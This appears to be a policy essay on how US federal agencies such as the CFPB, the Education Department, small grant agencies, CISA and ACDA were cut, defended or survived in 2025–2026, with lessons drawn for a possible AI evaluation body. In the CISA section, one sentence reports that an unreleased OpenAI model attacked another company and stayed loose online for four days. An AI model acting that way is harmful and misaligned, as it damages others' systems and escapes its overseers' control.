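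Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The Constitution allows the government to draw money from the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law", and the groups said that an open-ended right to take money from the Fed did not qualify. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by 7 to 2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorize spending it for stated purposes. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the arrangement let the Bureau escape the financial control that the Constitution gives Congress.

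The ruling let the Bureau keep its funding without an annual vote. But the law relied on the director to request the money, and by 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, wanted to get rid of the agency. That fall, while courts were blocking mass layoffs, he declined to request more. The law allows transfers from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and Justice Department lawyers justified his decision by interpreting that phrase as profits. The Fed had been losing money since 2022.

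Amy Berman Jackson, the federal judge handling a lawsuit by the Bureau's employees, rejected that reading at the end of December. According to Wake Up To Politics, she ruled that the refusal was an attempt to get around earlier court orders and close the Bureau, and she ordered Vought to ask for the money. He requested $145 million in January 2026, in a letter telling the Fed's chair that he disagreed with the court.

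That sum was probably about the most he could have requested, because Congress had already lowered the cap. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, cut it from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Republicans passed the law through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. They had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules of reconciliation.

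Independent funding made the Bureau harder to attack because its opponents had to pass a law to cut its money, while opponents of an ordinary agency can decline to renew its funding. It gave less protection when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress and could pass such a law without votes from the other party.

The lower cap may also outlast the administration. Vought had told an appeals court that the Bureau would run out of money in the fourth quarter of 2026 if it kept its existing staff. In July 2026 its chief financial officer told Judge Jackson that it could pay its current staff indefinitely, as long as its costs rose no faster than a federal index of labor costs. He attributed the improvement to savings and staff departures, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026). A future director who wanted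 to restore the old workforce would probably need Congress to raise the cap first.

### The fight over the Bureau's staff

Jackson had issued an injunction in March 2025 that barred mass layoffs and other steps that would keep the Bureau from doing what the law requires. The administration had been trying to dismiss up to 90 percent of the employees. In August an appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the administration, but in December the full appeals court set that ruling aside.

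On March 31, 2026, Vought adopted a smaller plan. In CFPB (2026), a motion filed the same day, government lawyers wrote that the plan replaced all earlier ones and that the Bureau's leaders would not close it. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) puts the proposed cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) puts it at around half of the remaining staff. Both could be right if, for example, a third of the original employees had already left, since dismissing half of the rest would bring the total reduction to two-thirds.

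In June, the appeals court refused to let the plan start immediately and sent it to Jackson for review. The court did not decide how far an administration may shrink an agency without Congress, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) calls the fundamental question in the case.

Trump nominated Brian Johnson to lead the Bureau. Johnson was an executive at the bank Capital One and had been the Bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. In CFPB and NTEU's *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026), the Bureau and the employees' union then asked Jackson to pause the dispute over layoffs until 60 days after the Senate confirmed Johnson, or until January 3, 2027, if the Senate had not confirmed him by then. Jackson agreed but left open what would happen in January. The injunction stayed in force during the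 pause.

Johnson told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many people the Bureau needed (Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). In September the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 to send his nomination to the full Senate, with every Democrat opposed (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)). By then the injunction had kept the Bureau open for a year and a half, long enough for the administration to go from trying to remove nearly all the staff to letting a new director decide how many to keep.

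However, an injunction against layoffs does not stop people from leaving. The pause did not cover an order for employees to return to the office, and because the Bureau had closed its regional offices, some would have to move to Washington. Banking Dive quotes Vought's warning that anyone who declined reassignment to another location would lose their job. A Consumer Finance Monitor article described the order as looking like a "backhand reduction in force".

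Even the Bureau's opponents doubted that these measures would last. At a House hearing in July, Republicans broadly agreed that administrative changes were not enough and asked Vought how to write permanent limits on the Bureau's power into law (Berry, 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*). Vought said the Bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged them to restrict its funding and authority further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*).

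### The Department of Education

Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, and Republicans have talked about closing it since Ronald Reagan's 1980 presidential campaign. States and localities run American schools and pay most of their costs. The Department distributes federal money for poor and disabled pupils, manages student loans, and enforces civil rights law in education.

In March 2025 Trump ordered the education secretary, Linda McMahon, to take all necessary steps to "facilitate the closure" of the Department, to the extent the law permitted. The Department had just announced that it would lay off about 40 percent of its workforce. A district judge, Myong Joun, blocked the layoffs and an appeals court agreed, but in July the Supreme Court let them proceed and did not explain why.

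That decision applied only while the case continued. Joun still has to decide whether these were ordinary layoffs, which the executive branch may make, or a disguised and unlawful attempt to abolish the Department. In early 2026 he ordered the administration to hand over documents that might help answer that question. The suing states also amended their complaint to argue that the layoffs were preventing the Department from meeting its legal obligations.

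The Supreme Court gave no reasons, so it is hard to say why judges protected the Bureau's staff and not the Department's. The size of the cuts may have mattered. An agency can plausibly say it will still do what the law requires if it keeps 60 percent of its staff, but not if it keeps 10 percent. If courts reason this way, they will tend to stop an administration from emptying an agency all at once, but let it remove a large part of the agency and wait.

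The Department also moved much of its work to other departments. It signed 10 agreements with the departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, the Interior, State and the Treasury, and the Treasury took over managing defaulted student loans. In June 2026 the Department announced the most contentious transfers so far, under which Health and Human Services would run its special education programs and the Justice Department would investigate civil rights complaints (Miranda, 2026, *Trump administration further guts U.S. Education Department*).

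These agreements transfer work to other departments but leave the Education Department formally in charge. Health and Human Services will administer the grants, monitor state compliance and collect the data, but "at the direction of" the Education Department's special education office. The Education Department's civil rights office keeps its own leadership "in accordance with federal law", while Justice Department lawyers evaluate, investigate and resolve the complaints. Officials can therefore say that the Education Department still performs every duty its statutes assign to it. The Justice Department made a similar argument about USAID.

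Congress declined to cut the Department's funding for 2026. Schools and students kept receiving money, but this did not stop the transfers. It may even have made them easier to accept, because a school district that receives the same grant has little reason to care which department sends it. American farmers had a similar attitude to USAID. Parents of disabled children have more reason to care, since they depend on officials who know special education law and will enforce it against a school. Disability and civil rights groups, teachers' unions and congressional Democrats condemned the June transfers but had not stopped them.

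The administration had trouble describing the Department as useless. In September 2026 it was promoting the Department's help for states while still trying to close it (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump Admin. Touts Ed. Dept.'s Help for States*). In October, McMahon was still committed to closing it and spoke of putting herself out of a job (Nelson, 2026, *Linda McMahon plans to 'fire' herself from the Department of Education*). But only Congress can abolish the Department, and closure was becoming less likely. Democrats had set out plans in September to prevent it if they did well in the midterm elections (Heckman, 2026, *Education Department shutdown plans face a new hurdle*), and they won both chambers in November.

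From January 2027, a Democratic majority will be able to block any bill to abolish the Department and to write spending bills that limit further transfers, although Trump could veto those. Rehiring the staff will probably have to wait for a different president. Wake Up To Politics points out that a future administration would have the legal authority and the money to do it, because Congress never took either away. The Bureau's supporters have a harder task, because Congress did cut its funding.

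### Measuring capacity instead of survival

Both agencies would count as survivors in studies of termination. Bednar and Lewis (2023), in *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, addressed something closer to hollowing out by studying how much effort presidents put into an agency's capacity, meaning the resources, information and processes it needs to do its work. They argue that a president can build this capacity, neglect it or deliberately dismantle it, and that neglect is the normal choice.

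Their explanation is that voters reward new policies and seldom notice good management, which may not pay off until a president has left office. Even an administration that cares about a program can neglect the agency behind it. Barack Obama's health care law depended on online insurance marketplaces, but his administration put more effort into designing the policy than into preparing the department that had to launch them, and the launch was a disaster. Dismantling an agency takes effort, and a president who merely dislikes its work can usually get what he wants by ignoring it. Bednar and Lewis therefore expected presidents to dismantle an agency only when doing so would please their own voters without causing a failure that the public would punish.

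To measure presidential attention, they recorded how long George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden took in their first terms to send the Senate a nominee for each vacant post. They used the Cox model with nomination, rather than an agency's end, as the event, so a higher hazard ratio means a faster nomination.

| Type of position | Hazard ratio for a nomination |
|---|---|
| Only policy, legal or legislative work | 1.59 |
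| Only management, finance or personnel work | 0.65 |
| In an agency far from the president's views, compared with one close to them | 0.74 |

The people who would manage an agency's staff, money and systems thus tend to arrive late under both parties. Bednar and Lewis doubt that a shortage of good managers explains this, because many current and former officials have the right skills, and White House personnel staff from six administrations rarely mentioned one. An Obama official told them that policy jobs came first partly because career staff could often handle the management jobs in the meantime. Some of the delay may therefore do little harm.

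An agency's perceived politics affected how quickly presidents nominated people to it. Obama took an average of 134 days for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a liberal reputation, and 191 days for the Department of Homeland Security. In his first term, Trump took 384 days for the EPA and 250 for Homeland Security. Whether an agency handled one of the president's priorities mattered less than expected. In the preferred model, nominations to such agencies were only about 6 percent more likely at any given time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

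Bednar and Lewis also used the 2020 survey of federal executives that Devins and Lewis drew on. More than half of the 1,216 who answered said the White House made little or no effort to ensure that their agency had what it needed, and about 21 percent reported a good deal of effort. Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to report strong support from the then-Republican White House, so the answers partly reflect respondents' politics.

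The most relevant result for 2025 suggests that an unfriendly president's attention can be worse for an agency than his indifference. In conservative agencies, being a presidential priority raised reported White House support by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. In liberal agencies, it lowered support by about 0.1. Bednar and Lewis give USAID as an example. The difference between the two effects was only borderline statistically significant.

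Events five years later fit this pattern. USAID, the Bureau and the Department of Education all did work that conservatives had long criticized, and Republicans had long promised to close the Department of Education. By transferring the Department's work and continuing its grants, the administration also reduced the risk of a failure that voters would notice. But looking only at three agencies known for having been attacked cannot establish why the administration chose them. Bednar and Lewis criticize earlier research on the same grounds, saying it built theories from dramatic cases and ignored the many agencies that presidents left alone. Ideology alone also explains too little, since both Trump, in his first term, and Biden sought more staff and money for the Justice Department's antitrust division, which enforces competition law against businesses.

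The 2025 cuts also went far beyond a few disliked agencies. Wake Up To Politics cites Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who calls them the largest peacetime reduction in the federal workforce on record. The civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth that year, while the Department of Education laid off about 40 percent of its staff and USAID lost nearly everyone.

The events of 2025 also showed a limit of using nominations to measure investment. Trump filled the top job at the Department of Education within weeks, and the person he chose set about closing the department. The Bureau went without a confirmed director for more than a year and a half, and the administration paused layoffs there because it had nominated one. Bednar and Lewis acknowledge that a president who wants to disable an agency benefits from having a loyal leader inside it.

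Hollowing out an agency also limits what later presidents can do with it. Bednar (2025) argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* that a president needs both the authority to direct an agency and enough skilled staff there to carry out the directions. Presidents who want less regulation need both too, because repealing a rule usually requires the same lengthy procedure as writing one. Since the Supreme Court's 2020 decision on the Bureau, presidents have been able to fire its director at will. A president who wants an active Bureau could therefore replace the director on the first day, but would still have to find investigators and bank examiners, and the money to pay them.

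## Small grant agencies that Congress kept funding in 2026

In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding almost in half. Early in 2026, the same Congress refused to end dozens of other agencies and programs that Trump wanted to eliminate. They included AmeriCorps, which oversees a network of community service programs; the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, teaching and public programs; and the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS). All three give grants across the country, and they survived partly because the recipients defended them. But Congress also kept agencies that give no grants, so something else must have helped to protect the group.

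### Three attempted closures

DOGE moved to cut all three agencies in the spring of 2025. It put almost all of AmeriCorps' staff on leave and ordered the agency to end nearly half of its grants, Wake Up To Politics reports. It wanted NEH to cut its staff by up to 80 percent and cancel every grant made under Biden. The entire IMLS staff was put on leave.

Judges reversed much of this. One ordered AmeriCorps to restore its staff and grants, and others restored the humanities and library grants. Meanwhile, the administration asked Congress to eliminate all three agencies in the budget for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

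In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill on a party-line vote that would have cut AmeriCorps's funding by 49 percent, according to Voices for National Service, a group that lobbies for AmeriCorps. Negotiators from both parties and chambers then restored nearly all of the money. The group's *Final FY26 Labor-HHS-Education Spending Bill Includes Near-Level Funding for AmeriCorps* reports that the main loss was $10 million for salaries and expenses. The Congressional Research Service's *National Foundation on the Arts and Humanities* (2026) shows that NEH and IMLS did about as well.

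| Agency | 2025 | 2026 | House committee's proposal for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriCorps | $1.26 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.22 billion |
| IMLS | $294.8 million | $291.8 million | $291 million |
| NEH | $207 million | $207 million | $135 million |

### Checking the count of 44 out of 46

Trump asked Congress to eliminate 46 agencies and programs in fiscal 2026, and Wake Up To Politics found that Congress rejected 44 of the requests. Congress agreed to close the Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation, which had nearly finished its work, and gave no money to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had already shut down.

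*46 programs Trump wants to eliminate, according to his proposed budget* (Desjardins, 2025) does list 46 entries. Congressional documents and analyses by other groups confirm that at least eight of the 44 received money. But many of the entries are not agencies. Four are wildlife grant programs, for example, and the Economic Development Administration appears separately from the grants it makes.

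Congress also made deep cuts to some of the 44. The parent agency of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, received $653 million, about a quarter less than the 2025 figure on Desjardins' list. The Wilson Center, a foreign policy research institute, got $5 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, down from $15 million.

### What happened to the money

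An agency can receive its full appropriation and still fail to deliver the money, or deliver it to different people. AmeriCorps did spend its 2025 money after the judge's order, and the administration confirmed that September that all of it was going out. But grants had been late that summer, and a service program that recruits for the school year can't make much use of money that arrives in winter. Voices for National Service persuaded Congress to add nonbinding language to the 2026 law urging the agency to pay states on time.

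The largest program on the list of 46 helps about 6 million poor households pay their energy bills. Congress gave it about $4 billion, slightly more than the year before. By then the administration had closed the office that ran it, and it was unclear who had taken over, according to Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tight 2026 Non-Defense Funding Rejects Trump’s Proposed Deep Cuts*. (The center is a liberal think tank.)

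The administration changed the purpose of some of NEH's money. The agency has $7 million a year for special initiatives, which in 2025 included a program on democracy, equity and climate change. In 2026 the money went to the country's 250th anniversary and to statues for Trump's National Garden of American Heroes. NEH (2026) told Congress that it was coordinating closely with the White House on the garden and would pay for more statues in 2027. In *Republicans Advance Partisan Interior Funding Bill*, House Appropriations Committee Democrats accuse the administration of using the agency as a "slush fund" for the garden and a triumphal arch. The $7 million is only about 3 percent of NEH's budget, so whether the charge is fair depends on how much other grant money officials diverted.

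IMLS, which DOGE had tried to empty, was still open and planning ahead in September 2026, but it too had changed its emphasis. That month, *The Institute of Museum and Library Services is Accepting Fiscal Year 2027* invited applications for the next year's grants and stressed American history.

### The requests for 2027

The administration tried again in its fiscal 2027 budget, requesting about $67 million for NEH and the National Endowment for the Arts combined, down from $414 million. The figure follows from a comparison by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House committee proposed $135 million for each endowment, a cut of about a third.

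The same committee proposed cutting AmeriCorps by 2.6 percent, after proposing a 49 percent cut a year earlier. The National Summer Learning Association's *June 8 Federal Policy Update* (2026) credits lobbying for the change. The committee may instead have seen little point in repeating a cut that the final deal had already reversed. It was harsher on a Labor Department office that checks federal contractors for discrimination. The office was one of the 44 that Congress had kept, with $101 million in 2026, and the House bill would eliminate it, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

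Senate Republicans proposed to keep at least some of the others. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes money for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for the poor, and for the tiny Marine Mammal Commission. The committee released its last five bills on November 16 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), but they came only from the Republican side, according to AASA's *Senate Appropriations Committee Releases Partisan FY27 Proposal*.

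None of this was final at the start of December 2026. A stopgap law was due to expire on December 11, and senators expected another that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Another stopgap would help the agencies because it would probably keep their funding near the 2026 level and leave the final decision to the new Democratic Congress.

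### How clients protect an agency

In the standard account of clientele support, a program's costs are spread over many people while its benefits go to a few organizations. IMLS costs each American less than a dollar a year, so no taxpayer has much reason to campaign against it. Voters are also busy and rarely follow federal policy closely, as the Cato Institute points out in an essay on why government programs fail. State library agencies, however, share $181.4 million by a population-based formula, an average of about $3 million for each state or territory. A library agency that stands to lose that much will notice a threat, and it has associations and campaign groups such as EveryLibrary to speak for it.

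A program's support in Congress depends as much on where its recipients are as on how organized they are. A program with a hundred grantees in one city has few defenders there. The library formula covers every state, so every senator would have to explain a cut to someone at home. Committees can add protection, because legislators often seek seats on the ones that handle programs important to their districts, so the people who write an agency's budget may value it more than Congress as a whole does.

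Formula grants should protect an agency better than competitive ones, since every state knows in advance what it would lose. They also leave officials less room to redirect the money. IMLS distributes about 62 percent of its budget through the library formula, while NEH sends 31 percent to state humanities councils by formula. The House committee's 2027 proposal fits this pattern, with level funding for IMLS and a deep cut for NEH. But two agencies are weak evidence, especially since different subcommittees handle their budgets.

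### Policy feedback

Clientele support explains why existing beneficiaries defend an agency. According to policy feedback theory, the agency may have created those beneficiaries, or at least given them a reason to organize. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) describes policy feedback as the way federal programs change the political setting for later decisions about them.

The political scientist Paul Pierson developed the theory in the early 1990s. He described how programs give people resources they can use in politics, such as money and reasons to form groups, and how they affect people's understanding of their interests and what they expect from government. Americans who have paid into Social Security for decades, for instance, plan their retirement around it and believe they have earned the benefit.

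In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson argued that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programs less than they had hoped because politicians can claim credit for creating a program, but the people who lose from cutting it will know whom to blame. Governments therefore look for cuts that are hard to see. Thatcher's government, for example, began raising the basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings, which saved little in the first year but a great deal over time.

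Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform is safer once people have made investments that would lose value if it were reversed. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their routes around hubs and new companies entered the market, so going back would have been very costly for them. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but no powerful group had built its business around a simple tax code, and lobbyists soon won new breaks.

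Benefits alone do not guarantee this kind of support. Scheffler (2024) notes that Congress and the courts repealed or weakened several important parts of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, some before they had taken effect. One was the Independent Payment Advisory Board, an expert body meant to limit the cost of Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Congress abolished it in 2018, before any president had appointed a member. No one relied on the board yet, and doctors and hospitals had reason to fear its decisions. Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization* (2023) is about how policies can mobilize opponents as well as supporters.

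### How long federal programs last

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the durability of all 2,059 federal programs created between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. An agency may run dozens of programs, and one can end without the agency closing. Studying programs also let them measure cuts.

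Their main explanatory variable was how far the party makeup of Congress had shifted from that of the Congress that created the program. After larger shifts, programs were more likely to end, and spending on them was more likely to fall. The number of programs ending rose sharply in Reagan's first year as president, when Republicans had also just taken control of the Senate. Lewis had found no clear effect of a hostile House majority on whether agencies ended. The two results are compatible if a hostile Congress usually cuts or ends an agency's programs but leaves the agency itself in place.

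The study also found that young programs were at greater risk. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a program in its first 10 years has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing into something else, or about 34 to 40 percent over the decade. AmeriCorps (created in 1993), NEH (1965) and IMLS (1996) were all well past their first decade when DOGE arrived.

Party turnover may also explain why the House committee treated IMLS more gently in 2027, since a Republican Congress created IMLS and Democratic ones created NEH and AmeriCorps. But AmeriCorps received only a small cut, which does not fit this explanation very well.

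### Other reasons the agencies survived

Without the court orders of 2025, AmeriCorps might have had few staff or grants left for Congress to fund. But a judge cannot make Congress appropriate money for the next year, so the orders don't explain the 2026 budget. Plaintiffs fighting the closure of Voice of America, in turn, cited the new appropriation as proof that Congress wanted it to continue.

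The eliminations may not have seemed worth a fight because they would have saved little. The amounts on Desjardins' list add up to about $18 billion, or roughly 2 percent of the $783 billion that Congress gave non-defense programs in 2026. More than half of the entries were under $100 million. But Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 even though the savings were small, and in 2026 it increased funding for the energy assistance program, the largest item on the list.

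Members of Congress were also defending their own power over spending. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that Trump proposed cutting non-defense appropriations by 21 percent, but Congress raised them by 1.1 percent, less than inflation. Congress also wrote detailed spending instructions into law for nearly 60 accounts, where it had previously relied on nonbinding guidance. Defending its spending power can explain why Congress kept bodies with few organized recipients, such as the Marine Mammal Commission and the Chemical Safety Board.

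But Congress defended that power selectively. It left out senior Democrats' proposed government-wide limits on withholding money, and in 2025 it had approved Trump's first rescission request. Foreign aid, whose main beneficiaries cannot vote in American elections, fell by 16 percent. USGLC's *FY26 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026), from a coalition that supports foreign aid, still praised the deal for "reasserting Congress’s role over spending". Appropriations for labor, health and education rose by 0.3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Clientele theory predicts this kind of difference.

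Senate procedure is probably the best alternative explanation. Ordinary spending bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had only 53 seats, so they needed some Democratic votes. This would explain why a House committee voted on party lines to halve AmeriCorps' budget but the final law left out the cut. A rescission needs only a simple majority, which would explain why public broadcasting lost its money even though it had local stations around the country.

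Nearly all of the 46 agencies survived, so the 2026 laws are a poor test of clientele theory, which is supposed to predict which agencies survive. Most likely, the need for Democratic votes blocked most of the eliminations, while clients affected how much money each agency got and on what terms. Clients may matter more in a Congress where one party can act alone.

### Clients for an agency that gives no grants

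An agency that evaluates AI systems has no money to hand out, so its clients would have to be people who need its work. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, one of the 46 bodies on the list, has such clients because it helps employers and unions settle disputes, and both sides lose something if it closes. The Chemical Safety Board, also on the list, has the same problem the Office of Technology Assessment had, since few of the people its accident reports protect will ever know they were protected.

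An evaluation body could make itself more like the mediation service. Government departments could use its tests before buying an AI system, and state regulators without their own experts could rely on its methods. Hospitals, banks and insurers could ask for its results when choosing products they can't easily test themselves, and AI companies might want them too. If Patashnik's argument applies here, these users would become reliable defenders only once they had built the tests into their contracts and procedures, because they would then have to pay for a replacement and would lose much more than if they only read the reports.

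An evaluation body would also benefit from having users in many states, because a hospital association can reach far more members of Congress than a few laboratories in California can. But it risks making enemies among the firms that use its work, since a test can make a company lose a sale. Grant agencies face less of this risk because grants rarely hurt the people who receive them.

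## Cybersecurity and arms control agencies as tests of the security mission

An agency that gives no grants may need fewer clients if politicians in both parties believe the country's safety depends on it. A security mission may protect an agency because both parties value national security, secrecy keeps critics from seeing much of the work, and a politician who cuts the agency risks being blamed for the next attack. Bipartisan creation might also help, because neither party would regard the agency as its opponents' work. Lewis emphasized the danger that those who lost the founding vote might try again to defeat the agency after an election, and a unanimous vote leaves no such losers.

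The histories of two US agencies give only limited support to these ideas. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps governments and companies defend computer networks and essential services such as water. Congress created it in 2018 almost without opposition, but it has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) negotiated weapons treaties and advised presidents on them from 1961 until the State Department absorbed it in 1999.

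### CISA's founding and the 2020 election

The House passed the CISA bill by voice vote in December 2017, and the Senate passed an amended version the following October. The House then approved that version unanimously, according to WaterISAC's *President Trump Signs Law Establishing DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018). Trump signed it on November 16, 2018. The law turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency with a clearer name and higher standing, and Chris Krebs, who had run the old unit, became its first director. Because the law mostly reorganized work the department already did, voting for it committed members of Congress to little.

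Two years later Trump fired Krebs. While Trump was contesting the 2020 election, Krebs had highlighted a statement by election officials that called it the "most secure in American history", according to the Associated Press' *US cybersecurity agency's future role in elections remains murky*. CISA had also run a website, Rumor Control, to rebut false claims about the vote, and ProPublica reports that the agency gave the White House research disproving many theories that hackers had changed the result. Republicans later accused CISA of working with social media companies to censor conservatives, which Jen Easterly, its director under Biden, denied.

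Lewis's party-based measure of turnover would not capture this break, because in 2025 CISA faced the same president who had signed its statute. Carpenter and Lewis's learning model fits better, since Trump believed CISA had acted against his wishes in 2020.

### What the administration cut and what it kept

Trump's second administration started with CISA's election work. In February 2025 it placed on leave 10 regional election security advisers and CISA's staff working on foreign disinformation, according to Michigan Public. It then ended funding for a center that shared threat warnings among election offices, which the Department of Homeland Security said no longer fitted its mission. By November 2025, CISA was largely absent from elections in several states where it would once have helped, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

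*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees had quit or lost their jobs by August 2026. Disinformation staff and election advisers probably account for only a small part of that number. CISA also lost a much larger share of its staff than the federal government as a whole did.

| Function | What had happened by late 2026 |
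|---|---|
| Countering foreign disinformation | The administration put the staff on leave |
| Election security | The administration put the regional advisers on leave and ended funding for the information-sharing center |
| Coordination with industry | The administration ended the existing council, and CISA was setting up a new structure |
| Defense of civilian federal networks | Continued, with fewer staff across the agency |
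| Rule on reporting cyber incidents | CISA was completing it |
| Cybersecurity grants for states and localities | Congress extended the program for short periods after letting it lapse |

CISA's remaining functions also suffered. The employee behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware attacks left the agency. State and local officials and industry leaders told a senator that CISA had become less responsive.

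The agency also lacked a permanent leader. The administration removed one acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Nick Andersen replaced him. The agency had gone nearly 22 months without a confirmed director by the time Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at the data company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency's capacity (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

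### Congress's defense of CISA

Congress protected CISA less well than it protected the small grant agencies, which lost almost nothing in the fiscal 2026 budget. Trump asked to cut CISA by $495 million, or 16 percent. A House subcommittee reduced the cut to 4.6 percent, according to MeriTalk, but negotiators from both chambers then agreed on $2.6 billion, roughly a tenth less than the year before.

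The negotiators did try to protect particular functions. Their deal included $39.6 million for election security, covering the regional advisers and the information-sharing center. They also instructed CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its "statutory missions", according to CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA*. But they put the staffing instruction in a statement accompanying the bill, not in the law itself.

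Being part of a large security department then caused CISA more trouble, because of a dispute over another agency's work. Many Democrats opposed funding for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which, like CISA, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the whole department went without appropriations from February 14 to April 30, 2026.

The administration's plans for the following year were contradictory. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the department would rebuild CISA, but the president's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million and almost 900 positions from the agency. In June the House Appropriations Committee proposed a smaller cut, which would give CISA about $2.35 billion.

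In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked another company and remained loose on the internet for four days. Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026) cites a Politico report that a growing number of Republicans wanted to restore CISA's staff and funding. They included Representative Morgan Luttrell, who had once voted to stop CISA from paying its director but now called the agency a defensive system that "protects everything that nobody pays attention to".

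That remark shows a weakness in the argument that cutting a security agency looks dangerous. If CISA prevents an attack, few people find out, so it has much the same problem as the Chemical Safety Board and the Office of Technology Assessment. The danger of cutting CISA became a strong political argument only after an incident that everyone could see.

The incident does not explain all of the rebuilding, because Andersen had announced plans to hire about 300 people months earlier. By September, roughly 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace only about a quarter of the people who had left. After the midterm elections, the Democrats in line to lead the homeland security committees promised to speed up the hiring and reverse the cuts (Starks, 2026, *What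 Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

CISA is a poor test of whether secrecy protects an agency because its most disputed work, a website that rebutted rumors for voters, had to be public. Critics might have found it harder to attack an intelligence agency whose work they could not see.

### How ACDA lost its independence

President Kennedy wanted arms control advice that was independent of the departments of State and Defense. The State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, which can conflict with pressing them about their weapons. Graham (2008) recalls in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* that John McCloy, Kennedy's sponsor for the bill to create a separate agency, told the Senate that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". Congress therefore created the agency and let its director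 go directly to the president.

The design produced results in the 1960s, when ACDA pushed for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over the State Department's opposition and then led the American side of the negotiations. Graham, a former ACDA official, thinks the treaty might not exist without the agency.

Support for ACDA was at first weaker than support for CISA. An amendment by the Republican senator Barry Goldwater to remove the agency's authority over disarmament studies failed by only 43 to 46, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate later authorized its funding by 79 to 0 in 1970 and 82 to 0 in 1977, but in 1973 the Nixon White House cut its budget by 30 percent. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, had attacked the SALT I agreements, which ACDA had helped negotiate to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Unanimous Senate votes therefore did not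 show that the agency was safe from the president, or even that every senator was happy with its work.

ACDA recovered from that cut within a few years under a new director, Fred Iklé, but its influence later declined again. Under Reagan its directors opposed arms control as often as they supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* notes that arms control expertise had meanwhile spread to other parts of the government, so presidents had less need of a specialized agency. In 1993 the State Department tried to take over ACDA, but the Defense and Energy Departments supported its independence, and it survived.

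The two parties also disagreed about whether ACDA's mission made the country safer. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued that the agency treated reducing weapons as a goal in itself, when arms control was only one way to protect national security. A politician who valued security highly could therefore still want to close ACDA.

After Republicans won Congress in 1994, Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, tried to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), USAID and the US Information Agency into the State Department. President Clinton helped ACDA's last director, John Holum, resist the plan in 1995. But Clinton soon needed Helms's cooperation on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Helms could delay the vote to ratify it. The United States had to ratify the treaty by early 1997 to be an original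 member and have the most influence over its inspections.

In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA would have to give up its independence. The administration was sacrificing the agency to save the convention, which ACDA itself had negotiated under an earlier director. Many supporters of arms control cared more about the policy than about the agency.

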